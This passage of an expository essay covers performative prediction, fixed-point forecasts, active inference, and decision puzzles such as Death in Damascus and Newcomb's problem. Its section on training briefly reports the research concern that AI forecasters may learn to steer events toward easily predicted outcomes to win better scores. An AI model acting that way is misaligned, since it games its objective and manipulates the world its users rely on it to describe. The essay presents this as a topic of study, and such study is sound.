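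*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves a similar impossibility result and offers two ways around it. One is to forecast the outcome separately for each way people might respond. If a forecast affects a patient's recovery only through her doctor's choice of treatment, the chance of recovery given a particular treatment doesn't depend on the forecast. Ordinary scoring rules still fail here, for much the same reason as in decision markets, but scoring rules can work if they suit the decision the forecasts inform.

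The other way is to score the gap between the forecast p and the probability it brings about, f(p). If y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes under the same forecast, such as the outcomes of two patients who heard the same figure, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − f(p))². A forecaster who has to keep this average small does best at a fixed point, where the average is zero, and has no reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

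### Training that leads to fixed points

A forecaster can also reach a fixed point by ignoring its influence on what it predicts. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine methods that adjust a prediction to fit the current probabilities, as if the prediction did not affect them, and then let the probabilities respond. They have in mind AI systems that answer questions and might otherwise learn to steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

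The simplest method is to retrain repeatedly, which applies f again and again. From nearby, this converges to a fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1. A gentler method moves the prediction a small fraction k of the way each time. This multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − k(1 − slope), so whenever the slope is below 1, however negative, the method converges if k is small enough. For the contrary motor with the imprecise sensor, the slope is −50, and applying f repeatedly threw the robot's credence from one extreme to the other. Moving 1% of the way each time roughly halves the distance to the fixed point at 0.5 with every step.

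A forecaster can use the gentler method without knowing f. After each prediction, it moves the prediction 1% of the way towards 1 if the event happened, or towards 0 if it didn't. On average, this moves the prediction 1% of the way towards f(p). So a forecaster that sees only outcomes can still reach a stable fixed point if it is allowed to make incorrect predictions along the way. Demski's epistemic constraint forbids such predictions.

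Learning can't select among the fixed points. In the newspaper example, small steps take a prediction of 0.55 to 0.1 and a prediction of 0.65 to 0.9, apart from chance fluctuations. With a copying actuator, nothing pulls the prediction up or down, so it drifts at random until it gets stuck near 0 or 1. A robot that starts with a credence of 0.7 has a 0.7 probability of ending up running its motor nearly every time, whether or not running is the better act.

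Two further methods in Treutlein and Hudson's post have the same effect. Low-regret learning algorithms end up with small prediction errors, as long as regret compares their predictions with the best predictions for the outcomes that occurred, rather than the best for the outcomes that other predictions would have caused. Markets of many small traders also settle close to fixed points, because a trader who can barely move the price gains more from predicting accurately than from influencing events.

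Other common methods also lead to the highest-scoring report. A system that tries out various reports and keeps those that scored well will learn to exploit its influence, even if nobody intended it to. A developer who trains many forecasting systems and selects the one with the best total score might also end up with a system that exploits its influence.

### Stable and optimal predictions

In the interview example, the performatively stable prediction, which best fits the data that its own use produces, had a larger error than the performatively optimal one. For a single probability under a score that strictly rewards honesty, "performatively stable" just means "fixed point". The word "stable" is misleading here, because the newspaper's 0.6 is performatively stable even though repeated retraining leads away from it.

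According to a survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), people who deploy models usually want the optimal one, but much of the research aims for stability as a substitute. Stability is easier to reach, mostly by retraining, and easier to certify, because checking it requires only data from the model in use, whereas optimality also depends on what other models would have caused.

The early replies to Morgenstern argued only that correct predictions exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can find them efficiently, even if the response to a prediction has jumps, as long as the algorithm may randomise. But Perdomo also proves that predictions can pass every test of calibration and still have the largest possible error.

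A copying actuator makes the robot act with a probability equal to its credence that it will act. At a credence of p, the average squared error is therefore p(1 − p). A robot that always has a credence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, but its error of 0.25 is larger than at any other credence, and a credence of 0 or 1 would reduce the error to zero. An observer who saw only the robot's record would think that the motor was inherently unpredictable.

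Neither notion includes the agent's preferences unless the measure of error does. If the error counts only how often a bad outcome occurs, the optimal prediction is the one that makes that outcome least frequent, even if the prediction is wrong. The best-fixed-point rule lies between the two notions, since it uses utility only to choose among correct predictions.

Two papers from 2026 show how much randomising helps when no single model is stable. In the first, Farina and Perdomo discuss Wisconsin schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A student's actual chance of graduating therefore jumps at the cutoff, and a map with a jump may have no fixed point. Farina and Perdomo prove that there is still a way to obtain a stable mixture, which is a set of models to draw from at random such that no single model would have done better on the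 resulting data. Drawing evenly from all the models that a low-regret learning algorithm has gone through gives such a mixture.

Their example of a map without a stable model is almost the same as the self-refuting proposition X. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher. But if one predicts 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half, each outcome occurs half the time, and no single prediction would have had an average squared error more than about 0.0005 lower for the same outcomes. Randomizing the prediction helps in much the same way as the small random error in Mennen's repair.

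Finding a stable model without randomising can be very hard. Let ρ measure how strongly predictions influence the data, relative to how sharply the error measure penalises wrong models. For a single probability and squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of f. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to the only stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, which also contains the problem of finding Foster and Hart's fixed-point forecasts.

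One still has to deploy each model to see how people respond, and a large company may be able to do so only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments needed from a power of 1/ε to roughly d · log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error and d is the number of model parameters. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% then about doubles the number of deployments, whereas the earlier method required at least a hundred times as many as before.

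They also show that the randomness is unnecessary if ρ is at most 1, because the average of the models in such a mixture is then itself stable. If ρ is above 1, the average can be unstable, as with the S-curve, whose steepest slope is 1.5. If a robot is certain in 70% of rounds that the motor will run, and certain in the other 30% that it won't, it is right every time. But if it always has the average credence, 0.7, its motor runs 78% of the time, so that credence is too low.

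## Active inference: building preferences into the prediction

An engineer can help a robot learn to use its motor by choosing a response curve that makes the useful credences stable. Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, changes the agent's predictions instead. The agent starts by expecting the outcomes it prefers, infers which acts would bring them about, and does what it expects itself to do.

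Someone standing outside in the cold prefers to be warm, so according to the theory she predicts that she will soon be at a comfortable temperature. That is much more likely if she goes inside than if she stays put, so she infers that she will go inside, and this expectation moves her legs. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026), it does so through reflexes, which contract the muscles until they feel the way the brain predicted they would.

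The self-prediction rule didn't specify which credence to start from, and active inference fills that gap with preferences. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) calls preferred outcomes "prior beliefs", meaning beliefs the agent has before it gets any evidence. The term is odd, since someone who is locked out may badly want to be warm without expecting to be. In practice, the models use one probability distribution for the outcomes the agent expects from each plan and another for the outcomes it prefers. The second distribution stays fixed whatever the agent learns.

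### Two ways to minimise prediction error

Supporters of active inference often summarise it by saying that perception and action both minimise prediction error. Paul Christiano, who worked on MIRI's research into languages that describe their own probabilities, pointed out that this phrase could refer to two quite different procedures.

In one procedure, an agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts all its beliefs until they are consistent, and then acts as it believes it will act. Christiano thinks this is equivalent to forming beliefs in the ordinary way and then acting to get what it wants, so the optimism is just an implementation detail. In the other procedure, the agent plans ahead so that its future observations will be easy to predict. A person might, for example, read a textbook to make the world less surprising, or lock herself in a dark room where nothing happens.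 Christiano suspected that Friston meant this more complicated procedure, and was sceptical that people work that way.

A standard objection to active inference is that an agent that minimizes surprise would stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that people expect light, activity and company, so a dark room would surprise them. Christopher King's *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want* (2025) accepts that this is technically true but argues that it misses the point. Entering a room can't change what a person sees at this instant. The only sensations she can change immediately are those of her own action. So King's agent picks the act that is least surprising now, however surprising its later sensations will be. It uses its preferences about the future as evidence about what it will do.

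The surprise of an event with probability p is −ln p. Suppose someone who likes food can go left into a dark room or right into a room containing one of ten equally likely dishes. Her credence that she will go right is 0.9, so the surprise of going right is 0.11 and that of going left is 2.30. Finding out which dish is on the right adds another 2.30, which brings the total there to 2.41, compared with 2.30 on the left. She would therefore choose the dark room if she minimised total surprise, but on King's account she goes right and eats.

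King also gives an example of a false belief that doesn't fulfil itself. After swallowing a mouthful of food, King thought there was some left and tried to chew it. King's teeth clacked together, but the belief didn't lead King to put more food in to make it true. On this account, people act out their beliefs about what they are about to do, but revise their beliefs about what has already happened.

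### From utilities to credences

An agent that acts on optimistic beliefs needs a rule for turning its preferences into credences about its acts. A common choice is

q(a) ∝ exp(β · EU(a)),

where ∝ means that the numbers on the right are divided by their total, so that the credences add up to 1. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how strongly the agent's preferences affect its credences. For the earlier example, in which the gamble A has an expected utility of 10, B has 6 and C has 0, the formula gives:

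| β | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C | Average utility if the agent acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 5.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.491 | 0.329 | 0.180 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 9.47 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | 9.999 |

The odds of A against B are exp(4β), which grow without limit as β increases. For very large β, the agent is practically certain that it will choose the best act, so it does what the expected-utility rule recommends. If several acts tie for best, the agent divides its credence equally among them.

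With a copying actuator, each row of the table is a fixed point, so the agent predicts itself correctly whatever β is. But it reaches the best fixed point only in the limit as β goes to infinity. At β = 0.5 it gets about half a unit less utility on average than at the best fixed point, because it still expects to do B about one time in eight and therefore does B that often.

The formula also depends on the scale of the utilities. If we multiply every utility by 10, the expected-utility rule recommends the same acts, but the credences change as if we had multiplied β by 10. An agent that follows the formula must therefore specify how strong its preferences are, not just how they compare.

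The exponential form isn't arbitrary. It is the q that maximises

Σ q(a) · EU(a) + H(q)/β,

where H(q) = −Σ q(a) · ln q(a) is the entropy of the credences, a measure of how spread out they are. At β = 0.5 the entropy term adds 0.80 to the average utility of 9.47, for a total of 10.27, whereas certainty of A gets 10 and no bonus. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, relates active inference to a theory of bounded rationality in which the agent pays a cost for moving away from its initial beliefs. If its initial credences in the acts are p(a), the same calculation gives q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(β · EU(a)).

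A more literal approach, which gives "planning as inference" its name, is to treat success as something the agent has already observed and use Bayes' rule to infer what it must have done. Suppose the probability of success given an outcome o is proportional to exp(β · U(o)). The inferred credence in an act is then proportional to the average of exp(β · U(o)) over its outcomes, rather than to the exponential of its average utility. Compare a certain utility of 6 with a lottery that yields 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, for an expected utility of 1. At β = 0.5 the certain option scores about 20 and the lottery about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the agent is practically certain that it will play the lottery. Someone who learns that she has become very rich should suspect that she bought a ticket, but this is no reason to buy one. Taking the average before the exponential, as in the formula for q(a)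 above, avoids the problem.

### Expected free energy

Most active-inference models score plans by their "expected free energy" and give more credence to plans with lower scores. If the agent can observe outcomes fully, the expected free energy of an act is

G(a) = Σ P(o|a) · ln [P(o|a) / C(o)],

where C(o) is the probability of o in the preference distribution. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. It is zero if they match exactly, and otherwise positive.

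If we set C(o) ∝ exp(β · U(o)), we get

−G(a) = β · EU(a) + H(a) + a constant,

where H(a) is now the entropy of the act's outcomes. An act with a certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and an act with n equally likely outcomes has an entropy of ln n. So an agent that minimises expected free energy maximises expected utility plus a bonus for uncertain outcomes.

The bonus can change the choice. The gamble A wins with probability 0.1, so its outcomes have an entropy of 0.325. If the alternative is a certain utility of 10.5, the expected-utility rule recommends the certain option. At β = 0.5 the gamble scores 5 + 0.325 = 5.325 and the certain option scores 5.25, so the agent gambles. At β = 1 the scores are 10.325 and 10.5, so the agent takes the certain option.

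*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) showed that for large β the bonus only breaks ties. It also showed that the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose optimally only when the agent plans one step ahead. Longer plans require a recursive version called "sophisticated inference", which takes into account what the agent will choose at each later step.

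Some supporters of active inference claim that it includes expected utility theory as a special case. Kuhn disputes the examples behind this claim. In one, an agent stands in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a punishment of −1 in the other, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which is which. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. An agent maximising expected utility would read the cue first, because that is worth 1 and guessing is worth 0 on average, but supporters said it would ignore the cue. Maximising expected utility already gives value to information that improves later choices, whereas expected free energy also rewards information that doesn't improve any choice when the agent can't see the state of the world directly.

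In Kuhn's example, a paraglider can try to climb a 1 km mountain, succeeding with probability 0.6, or a 1.5 km mountain, succeeding with probability 0.4. Both options have the same average height, 0.6 km, and the same entropy, so an active-inference agent with preferences based on height is indifferent. A risk-averse paraglider whose utility is, say, the square root of the height would choose the lower mountain (0.6 against 0.49). This is a fair point about how people usually write these models, but a modeller can put the square root into C(o) too, and then the active-inference agent also chooses the lower mountain.

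*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people value uncertain outcomes in this way. People chose between options containing snacks, with each snack in an option equally likely. In some trials the two options had nearly the same expected utility, but one had a higher entropy. Suppose one option contains a single snack and the other contains four snacks that are worth the same on average. The expected-utility rule ranks them equally. If people choose with probabilities proportional to exp(−G), they should pick the four-snack option four times as often as the single snack, because its entropy is ln 4. Schwartenbeck and colleagues found that people did prefer the option with more possible outcomes, and concluded that people maximise utility while keeping their options open.

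The result supports an entropy bonus better than it supports active inference, because someone who likes variety would make the same choices, and a utility function could include that preference. A later paper, *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022), points towards a similar explanation. It also linked people's choices to entropy, in a task designed to be dull, where people have an obvious reason to want variety.

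### When log-probabilities reverse the ranking

In the discussion where Christiano distinguished the two procedures, he also said that maximising expected utility is exactly the same as maximising expected log-probability under a distribution proportional to exp(U). Another commenter objected with an example that has two states, a good one with a utility of 0.001 and a bad one with a utility of 0. A reliable act leads to the good state with probability 0.99, and a coin toss leads to it with probability 0.5. The reliable act has the higher expected utility, but the preference distribution is almost even, about 0.50025 to 0.49975. If the agent scores each act by the average log-probability of the states under that act, weighted by the preference distribution, the reliable act scores about −2.31 and the coin toss about −0.69. The coin toss scores higher because its outcome probabilities are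 closer to the preference distribution.

The commenter noted that one can reverse the roles of the two distributions and average ln C(o) over the outcomes the act would produce. This restores the right order for every positive β, since ln C(o) is β · U(o) minus a constant. Christiano replied that an agent needs to specify the strength of its preferences as well as their order, and agreed that his formulation favours acts that produce a lot of entropy.

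Both were right. With the commenter's scoring, the reliable act overtakes the coin toss once β is above about 1,745, which puts more than 85% of the preference distribution on the good state. Expected free energy has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its entropy bonus favours the coin toss until β reaches about 1,300. These values of β look huge only because the utilities are so small.

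The choice between the two directions is still open in active inference. Kenny suggests planning with the divergence from the preferred outcomes to the predicted ones, which is the commenter's direction, because it takes much less computation. But if the agent gives even a slight preference to a state that an act can't lead to, the divergence for that act is infinite. An agent with mild preferences over several states would therefore reject every act whose outcome is certain, including the best one.

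### Actuators biased towards success

Demski considered borrowing from active inference to solve the problem of learning which fixed points exist. The actuator would shift the agent's credences towards better outcomes and copy the result, instead of copying the credences exactly. Demski argued that only optimal acts would then be fixed points, since the actuator would change every other set of credences.

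Whether this is true depends on how the actuator shifts the credences. Suppose it multiplies each credence by exp(β · EU(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An agent certain of C has credence 0 in A and B, and multiplication leaves both at 0. So certainty of C is still a fixed point, although C is the worst act. The standard active inference formula for updating beliefs about plans, which Kenny derives, is also multiplicative, so an agent that starts with zero credence in a plan never acquires any.

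But certainty of a bad act is unstable. With β = 0.5, each application multiplies the odds of A against C by about 148. If the agent starts with a credence of 0.0001 in A and the rest in C, its credence in A rises to 0.015, then 0.69, then 0.997. Demski's claim is therefore correct for stable fixed points under this actuator, and for all fixed points under an actuator that adds credence to the best act instead of multiplying its existing credence.

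| What the actuator does to the credences | Fixed points | Stable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies each by exp(0.5 · EU(a)) and rescales | Certainty of A, of B or of C | Certainty of A |
| Moves them 1% of the way to certainty of A | Certainty of A | Certainty of A |
| Replaces them with the exponential formula at β = 0.5 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 |

The multiplying actuator also makes learning much easier. The earlier robot got stuck at a credence of 0 because it gave some weight w to the false hypothesis that its motor runs with half the predicted probability. Even with the S-curve, a w above 0.2 trapped it. If running is worth 10 and staying off is worth 0, the multiplying actuator multiplies the odds of running by 148. Even at w = 0.9, the robot can then adopt a credence of 0.176, and the motor runs 97% of the time. Under the false hypothesis, the probability of running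 was only 0.088, so w falls to about 0.45 after a single run. The robot is trapped only if w starts above 0.996.

Demski wasn't satisfied with this solution, because the actuator now has to do part of the deciding. To shift credences towards better outcomes, it needs the expected utility of each act, or at least information about which act is best. The stronger the shift, the more of the useful fixed points the robot can learn. But then one might as well let the actuator pick the best act from the agent's beliefs about outcomes, which is the expected-utility rule and makes no use of self-prediction.

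Active inference usually puts the shift in the agent's own predictions and leaves the actuator simple, like a reflex. This answers the complaint about clever actuators, but it only moves the calculation into the predictions, because the agent still has to evaluate its acts before it can predict which one it will do.

### Agents that must infer their own acts

Many theories of movement say that a person usually knows what she has just done because her brain keeps a record of each motor command, called an "efference copy". In classical active inference, the agent keeps no such record. It predicts its movements, its reflexes carry them out, and it has to infer from its observations what it has been doing.

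In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), Filippo Torresan and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance. They simulated agents that know their past acts and agents that must infer them. An agent that must infer its acts treats a plan as a full sequence of acts, past and future. It gives a plan more credence the better the plan explains what the agent has seen so far and the lower its expected free energy from now on. Neither type knew at first where each move would take it.

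The first task was a T-shaped maze with 64 possible plans of three moves each. Ten agents of each type tried it 100 times. All the agents that knew their acts succeeded from the 33rd attempt onwards, apart from a few lapses. The agents that had to infer their acts took until the 36th attempt to reach this level and made a few more mistakes overall. The second task was a three-by-three grid with 256 plans of four moves, six of which led from one corner to the opposite one. The two types first reached a 100% success rate on attempts 37 and 38. Both then got worse and fell below 50% on some attempts, and the agents that had to infer their acts fell further. From about the 60th attempt, both mostly stayed above 60%.

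So in these very small and predictable worlds, an agent can do nearly as well by observing its own behaviour as by remembering it. The later drops have more to do with how the agents represented their preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) examined this in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, using the same grid and agents that had to infer their acts. They compared "hard" goals, which put nearly all the preference on one tile, with "soft" goals, which spread some of it over nearby tiles. They also compared agents that had a separate goal for each step, marking out a path to the corner, with agents that had only the final goal.

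With hard goals for each step, all ten agents succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. With soft goals for each step, learning took until about the 17th attempt, and some agents still failed occasionally. Agents with only a final goal took longer and had a sharp drop at around attempt 50. They could reach the goal only on the last of five steps, so they could spend at most 20% of their time there. Those with a soft final goal spent 15% of their time there, slightly more than the 14.2% for those with a hard one.

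The agents with only a final goal sometimes gave more credence to plans that failed than to plans that worked. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the divergence term in expected free energy. Suppose the preference distribution gives the goal tile 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. For each step, the divergence is 0.08 if the agent is certain to be at the goal, 4.61 if it is certain to be on some other tile, and 1.91 if it considers all nine tiles equally likely. A plan that the agent knows will work passes through three other tiles before the goal, so its total is 13.9. A plan whose effects are completely unknown totals only 7.6, which is better because lower totals are preferred. Giving the agent a goal for each step solves this, because the plan that follows the path then scores about 0.3.

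The agents still reached the corner fairly often because they added up the credences of all the plans that recommended each next move and made the move with the highest total, rather than following the most probable plan. The six successful plans use only moves to the right and down, so together they could outweigh a failing plan with a higher credence than any of them.

The same flaw also leads agents to explore. An agent that follows an unfamiliar plan learns what it leads to, and its credence in the plan falls if the plan fails. This partly solves the problem of acts that nobody takes, but only when the agent is unsure of their results. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent is certain that taking the $10 would get it nothing. Its prediction of the result has no entropy, so taking the $10 gets no bonus and the agent still takes the $5.

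## Expected utility when the agent has a credence about its own act

An active-inference agent expects to do what it prefers, and this expectation leads it to act accordingly. In several theories from philosophy and economics, the agent instead takes the act with the highest expected utility, but the expected utilities depend partly on how likely the agent thinks it is to perform each act. Settling on an act can therefore raise or lower that act's expected utility.

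### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will be waiting in whichever city his appointment book names, and the book is based on very reliable predictions of where the man will be. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the story into decision theory in 1978. The man's choice is difficult because any reason to think he will be in a city is also a reason to expect Death there.

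Let q be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, and suppose that Death is in Aleppo with chance q and in Damascus with chance 1 − q. Survival is worth 10, and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. Then

EU(Aleppo) = 10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q,

EU(Damascus) = 10q.

If the man is certain that he will stay in Damascus, staying is worth 0 and going to Aleppo is worth 9. If he is certain that he will go to Aleppo, going is worth −1 and staying is worth 10. So whichever act he is certain he will perform, he prefers the other.

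Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed a test for such decisions. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an act and works out what her credences would then be. The act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility given those credences. The test depends on deciding and acting being separate, because someone who has decided on one act can still ask what would happen if she did another. Jeffrey used it to argue that evidential decision theorists should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the Damascus case neither act is ratifiable, so the test gives the man no act to choose.

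### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a loop. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act from its current credences, raises its credence that it will do the acts that look better, and then recalculates. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) argues that an agent should become more confident that it will do the act with the highest current expected utility if it expects to choose by expected utility and its current expected utilities are its best estimates of its final ones.

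Suppose the man raises his credence in Aleppo by 0.02 for each unit by which Aleppo is ahead. His new credence is then

q + 0.02(9 − 20q) = 0.6q + 0.18.

If his credence starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.72, 0.612 and 0.547, and eventually settles at 0.45. At that credence both cities have an expected utility of 4.5, so he has no reason to change it further. If the steps were five times as large, his new credence would be 0.9 − q, and it would alternate between 0.9 and 0 forever instead of settling. Under some of Skyrms's update rules, an agent that starts out certain of an act also stays certain of it. The multiplying actuator in active inference has the same weakness.

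It isn't obvious what the man should do once his credence reaches 0.45. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, treats the final credences as the decision, which philosophers call a mixed decision. A perfectly rational person doesn't have to go through the steps, because she already has the credences that deliberation would have led her to.

The motive for this is to avoid regret. According to Arntzenius, a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. She may know that tomorrow she will like oranges better than bananas, but she shouldn't now want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange. A man who firmly decides on Damascus or Aleppo regrets it immediately, but if he has a credence of 0.45 that he will go to Aleppo, he has no reason to wish for a different decision.

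Such an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only if the predictor's response varies continuously with the agent's credences, as in Brouwer's theorem. A predictor who paid only agents with final credences strictly between 0 and 1 would violate this condition. Arntzenius thinks that the laws of physics are probably continuous and that therefore no physical system could be such a predictor.

### The effect of the credence on Death

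The best-fixed-point rule gives a slightly different answer. With a copying actuator, the man goes to Aleppo with probability q, so the value of a fixed point is

V(q) = q(9 − 10q) + (1 − q) · 10q = 20q(1 − q) − q.

If the agent has credence q that it will go to Aleppo, the average of the two acts' expected utilities, weighted by its credence in each act, is highest at q = 0.475, where it is 4.5125, compared with 4.5 at q = 0.45. A deliberating agent wouldn't stay at 0.475, because Aleppo then has an expected utility of 4.25 and Damascus 4.75. It would shift credence towards Damascus until q fell to 0.45.

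Raising q a little has two effects. The man becomes more likely to go to Aleppo, which changes his expected utility at a rate of 9 − 20q. Death also becomes more likely to be in Aleppo, which makes Aleppo worse and Damascus better, each at a rate of 10. Since the man goes to Damascus with probability 1 − q and to Aleppo with probability q, the second effect changes his expected utility at a rate of 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q.

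At q = 0.45, the first effect is 0 and the second is 1, so a higher credence in Aleppo would be an improvement. At q = 0.475, the effects are −0.5 and 0.5, so they cancel. The man ignores the second effect when he deliberates, because he compares the two cities as if Death's location were unaffected by his choice.

The difference is larger if the journey subtracts more utility. When it subtracts 6, deliberation settles at q = 0.2, which is worth 2, while the best fixed point is q = 0.35, which is worth 2.45.

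We can also see the difference by asking what turns the man's credence into an act. If he does what looks best given his credence, he goes to Aleppo whenever q is below 0.45 and stays whenever it is above. His belief map then jumps over the diagonal at 0.45. If we fill in the jump as Mennen does, 0.45 becomes the only fixed point, so the best-fixed-point rule must choose it too. With a copying actuator, every credence is a fixed point, and he can do a little better than at 0.45.

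Both calculations assume that Death responds to the man's credence. Suppose instead that Death foresees which city he will end up in, even if he leaves it to a random draw. Then he dies whatever he does, and the best fixed point is certainty that he will be in Damascus, which saves him the journey. But a man with a credence of q in going to Aleppo will still think that Death is there with probability q. His deliberation therefore still settles at 0.45, and he values each city at 4.5, even though he would die every time he faced this choice.

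### The murder lesion

A credence about an act can also be evidence about something that it doesn't affect. In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan used a case of this kind against causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. She is a good shot. A hit would be very good for her, but a miss would be very bad. She also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and makes them miss. Most people who shoot have it.

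Shooting doesn't cause the lesion. If Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, she also thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and would hit her target. Shooting then has the higher expected utility under the causal formula. Egan finds shooting irrational, because Mary knows that most people who shoot miss.

Suppose that a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0, and that Mary will miss if and only if she has the lesion. Suppose also that 90% of people who shoot have the lesion and 10% of those who don't. If x is her credence that she will shoot, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.1 + 0.8x, and the causal expected utility of shooting is

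10 − 20(0.1 + 0.8x) = 8 − 16x.

At x = 0.05, shooting is worth 7.2. If she is certain that she will shoot, it is worth −8.

Jim Joyce replied that Mary has stopped thinking too soon. As Huttegger explains, Joyce follows Skyrms in requiring an agent to take account of all her information before she acts. The value of 7.2 makes Mary more inclined to shoot, and this inclination is evidence that she has the lesion. As x rises, shooting looks worse, until at x = 0.5 both acts are worth 0 and, on Joyce's view, she may pick either. This answers the charge that causal decision theory tells her to shoot, but it still permits shooting, and Egan's intuition was that she shouldn't.

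Joyce's proposal differs from Arntzenius's in that Mary picks an act in the end instead of treating her divided credence as her decision. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that the mixed-decision approach relies on miscalculating expected utilities in many of Egan's cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

The best-fixed-point rule does badly here if one shares Egan's intuition. Under Mennen's causal reading of the belief map, Mary's expectation that she will shoot can't give her the lesion. If the probability of the lesion is 0.14, it stays at 0.14 at every fixed point, and the best fixed point is the one where she is certain she will shoot. The same reasoning favored petting the kitten in the parasite example, where it seemed sensible.

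### Thinking one's way to two boxes

Evidential decision theorists can deliberate in the same way. According to the tickle defence, they should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the defence assumes that an agent knows its own beliefs and desires. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know what its final beliefs will be. Skyrms asked whether deliberation would ever bring the agent to the point where the defence works.

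Let g be how much more probable the million is if the agent takes one box than if it takes two. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility if 1,000,000g is more than 1,000, that is, if g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

For example, let x be the agent's credence in two-boxing and let g = 3.2x(1 − x), so that g is 0.8 when x is 0.5. One-boxing then has the higher expected utility for every x between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. An agent that starts anywhere in this range moves towards one-boxing until x is about 0.0003, where the two acts tie, and stays there, almost certain that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts out almost certain of two-boxing ends up taking both boxes. So the tickle defence fails for most starting points.

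Huttegger objects to the assumption about g. He argues that an act should stop providing evidence because the agent has learned about its own inclinations, which it can do without becoming certain of what it will do. In his model, g therefore shrinks throughout deliberation, whatever the agent's credence in each act. Suppose g starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of thought. The agent moves towards one-boxing through the first nine rounds, after which g is about 0.0016. After the tenth, g is about 0.0008, and two-boxing has the higher expected utility from then on. The agent then reverses direction and becomes certain that it will take both boxes.

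In this model, the agent doesn't get stuck when the two acts have equal expected utility, because it may still have more to learn about itself. Ellery Eells had tried to save his tickle defence by supposing that an agent in a hurry avoids indecision. Huttegger replies that this adds a preference about how to deliberate, so it is a new decision theory and not a defence of the old one.

Huttegger doesn't claim that g always shrinks enough. An agent might believe that the predictor knows something about its decision-making that the agent can't discover by introspection. This belief needn't be irrational, but an agent who holds it thinks that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choices. In Huttegger's terms, it doesn't see itself as acting "with integrity".

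This exception is quite wide with the usual prizes, because a remaining difference of 0.002 is enough to keep the agent choosing one box. David Lewis had already complained that decision theory should also advise people who lack complete self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. That seems reasonable for settling a dispute between theories, but it offers little help to a person facing a predictor who uses a brain scanner.

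### Plans that one would carry out

Predictors and lesions are rare, but expectations also affect how people feel about what they get. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 is disappointed with $50,000. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, builds a theory of choice on this effect. In their model, a person's utility is the sum of ordinary "consumption utility" and a second term that compares each outcome with what she recently expected. A gain of size x adds ηx, and a loss of size x subtracts ηλx. Here η is the weight of gains and losses relative to consumption, and λ measures how much more a loss matters than an equal gain. For a loss-averse person, λ is above 1.

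Let η = 1 and λ = 3, and suppose that a shopper values a good at 10 and knows its price, p. If she expects to buy it and does, nothing surprises her, and her utility is 10 − p. If she expects to buy it and doesn't, she gains p in money and loses the good, so her utility is p − 30. She therefore carries out her plan to buy if

10 − p ≥ p − 30, that is, if p ≤ 20.

If she expects not to buy and doesn't, her utility is 0. If she buys after all, she gets 10 − p from consumption, plus a gain of 10 from the good, minus a loss of 3p from the payment, for a total of 20 − 4p. She carries out her plan not to buy if p is at least 5.

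A personal equilibrium is a plan that a person would carry out, given that she expects to. It is much like a ratifiable act, except that the expectation changes her preferences rather than her beliefs about the world. At any price from 5 to 20, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria.

| Price | Buying / not buying, if she expects to buy | Buying / not buying, if she expects not to | Personal equilibria | Better equilibrium |
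|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 / −26 | 4 / 0 | Buy | Buy |
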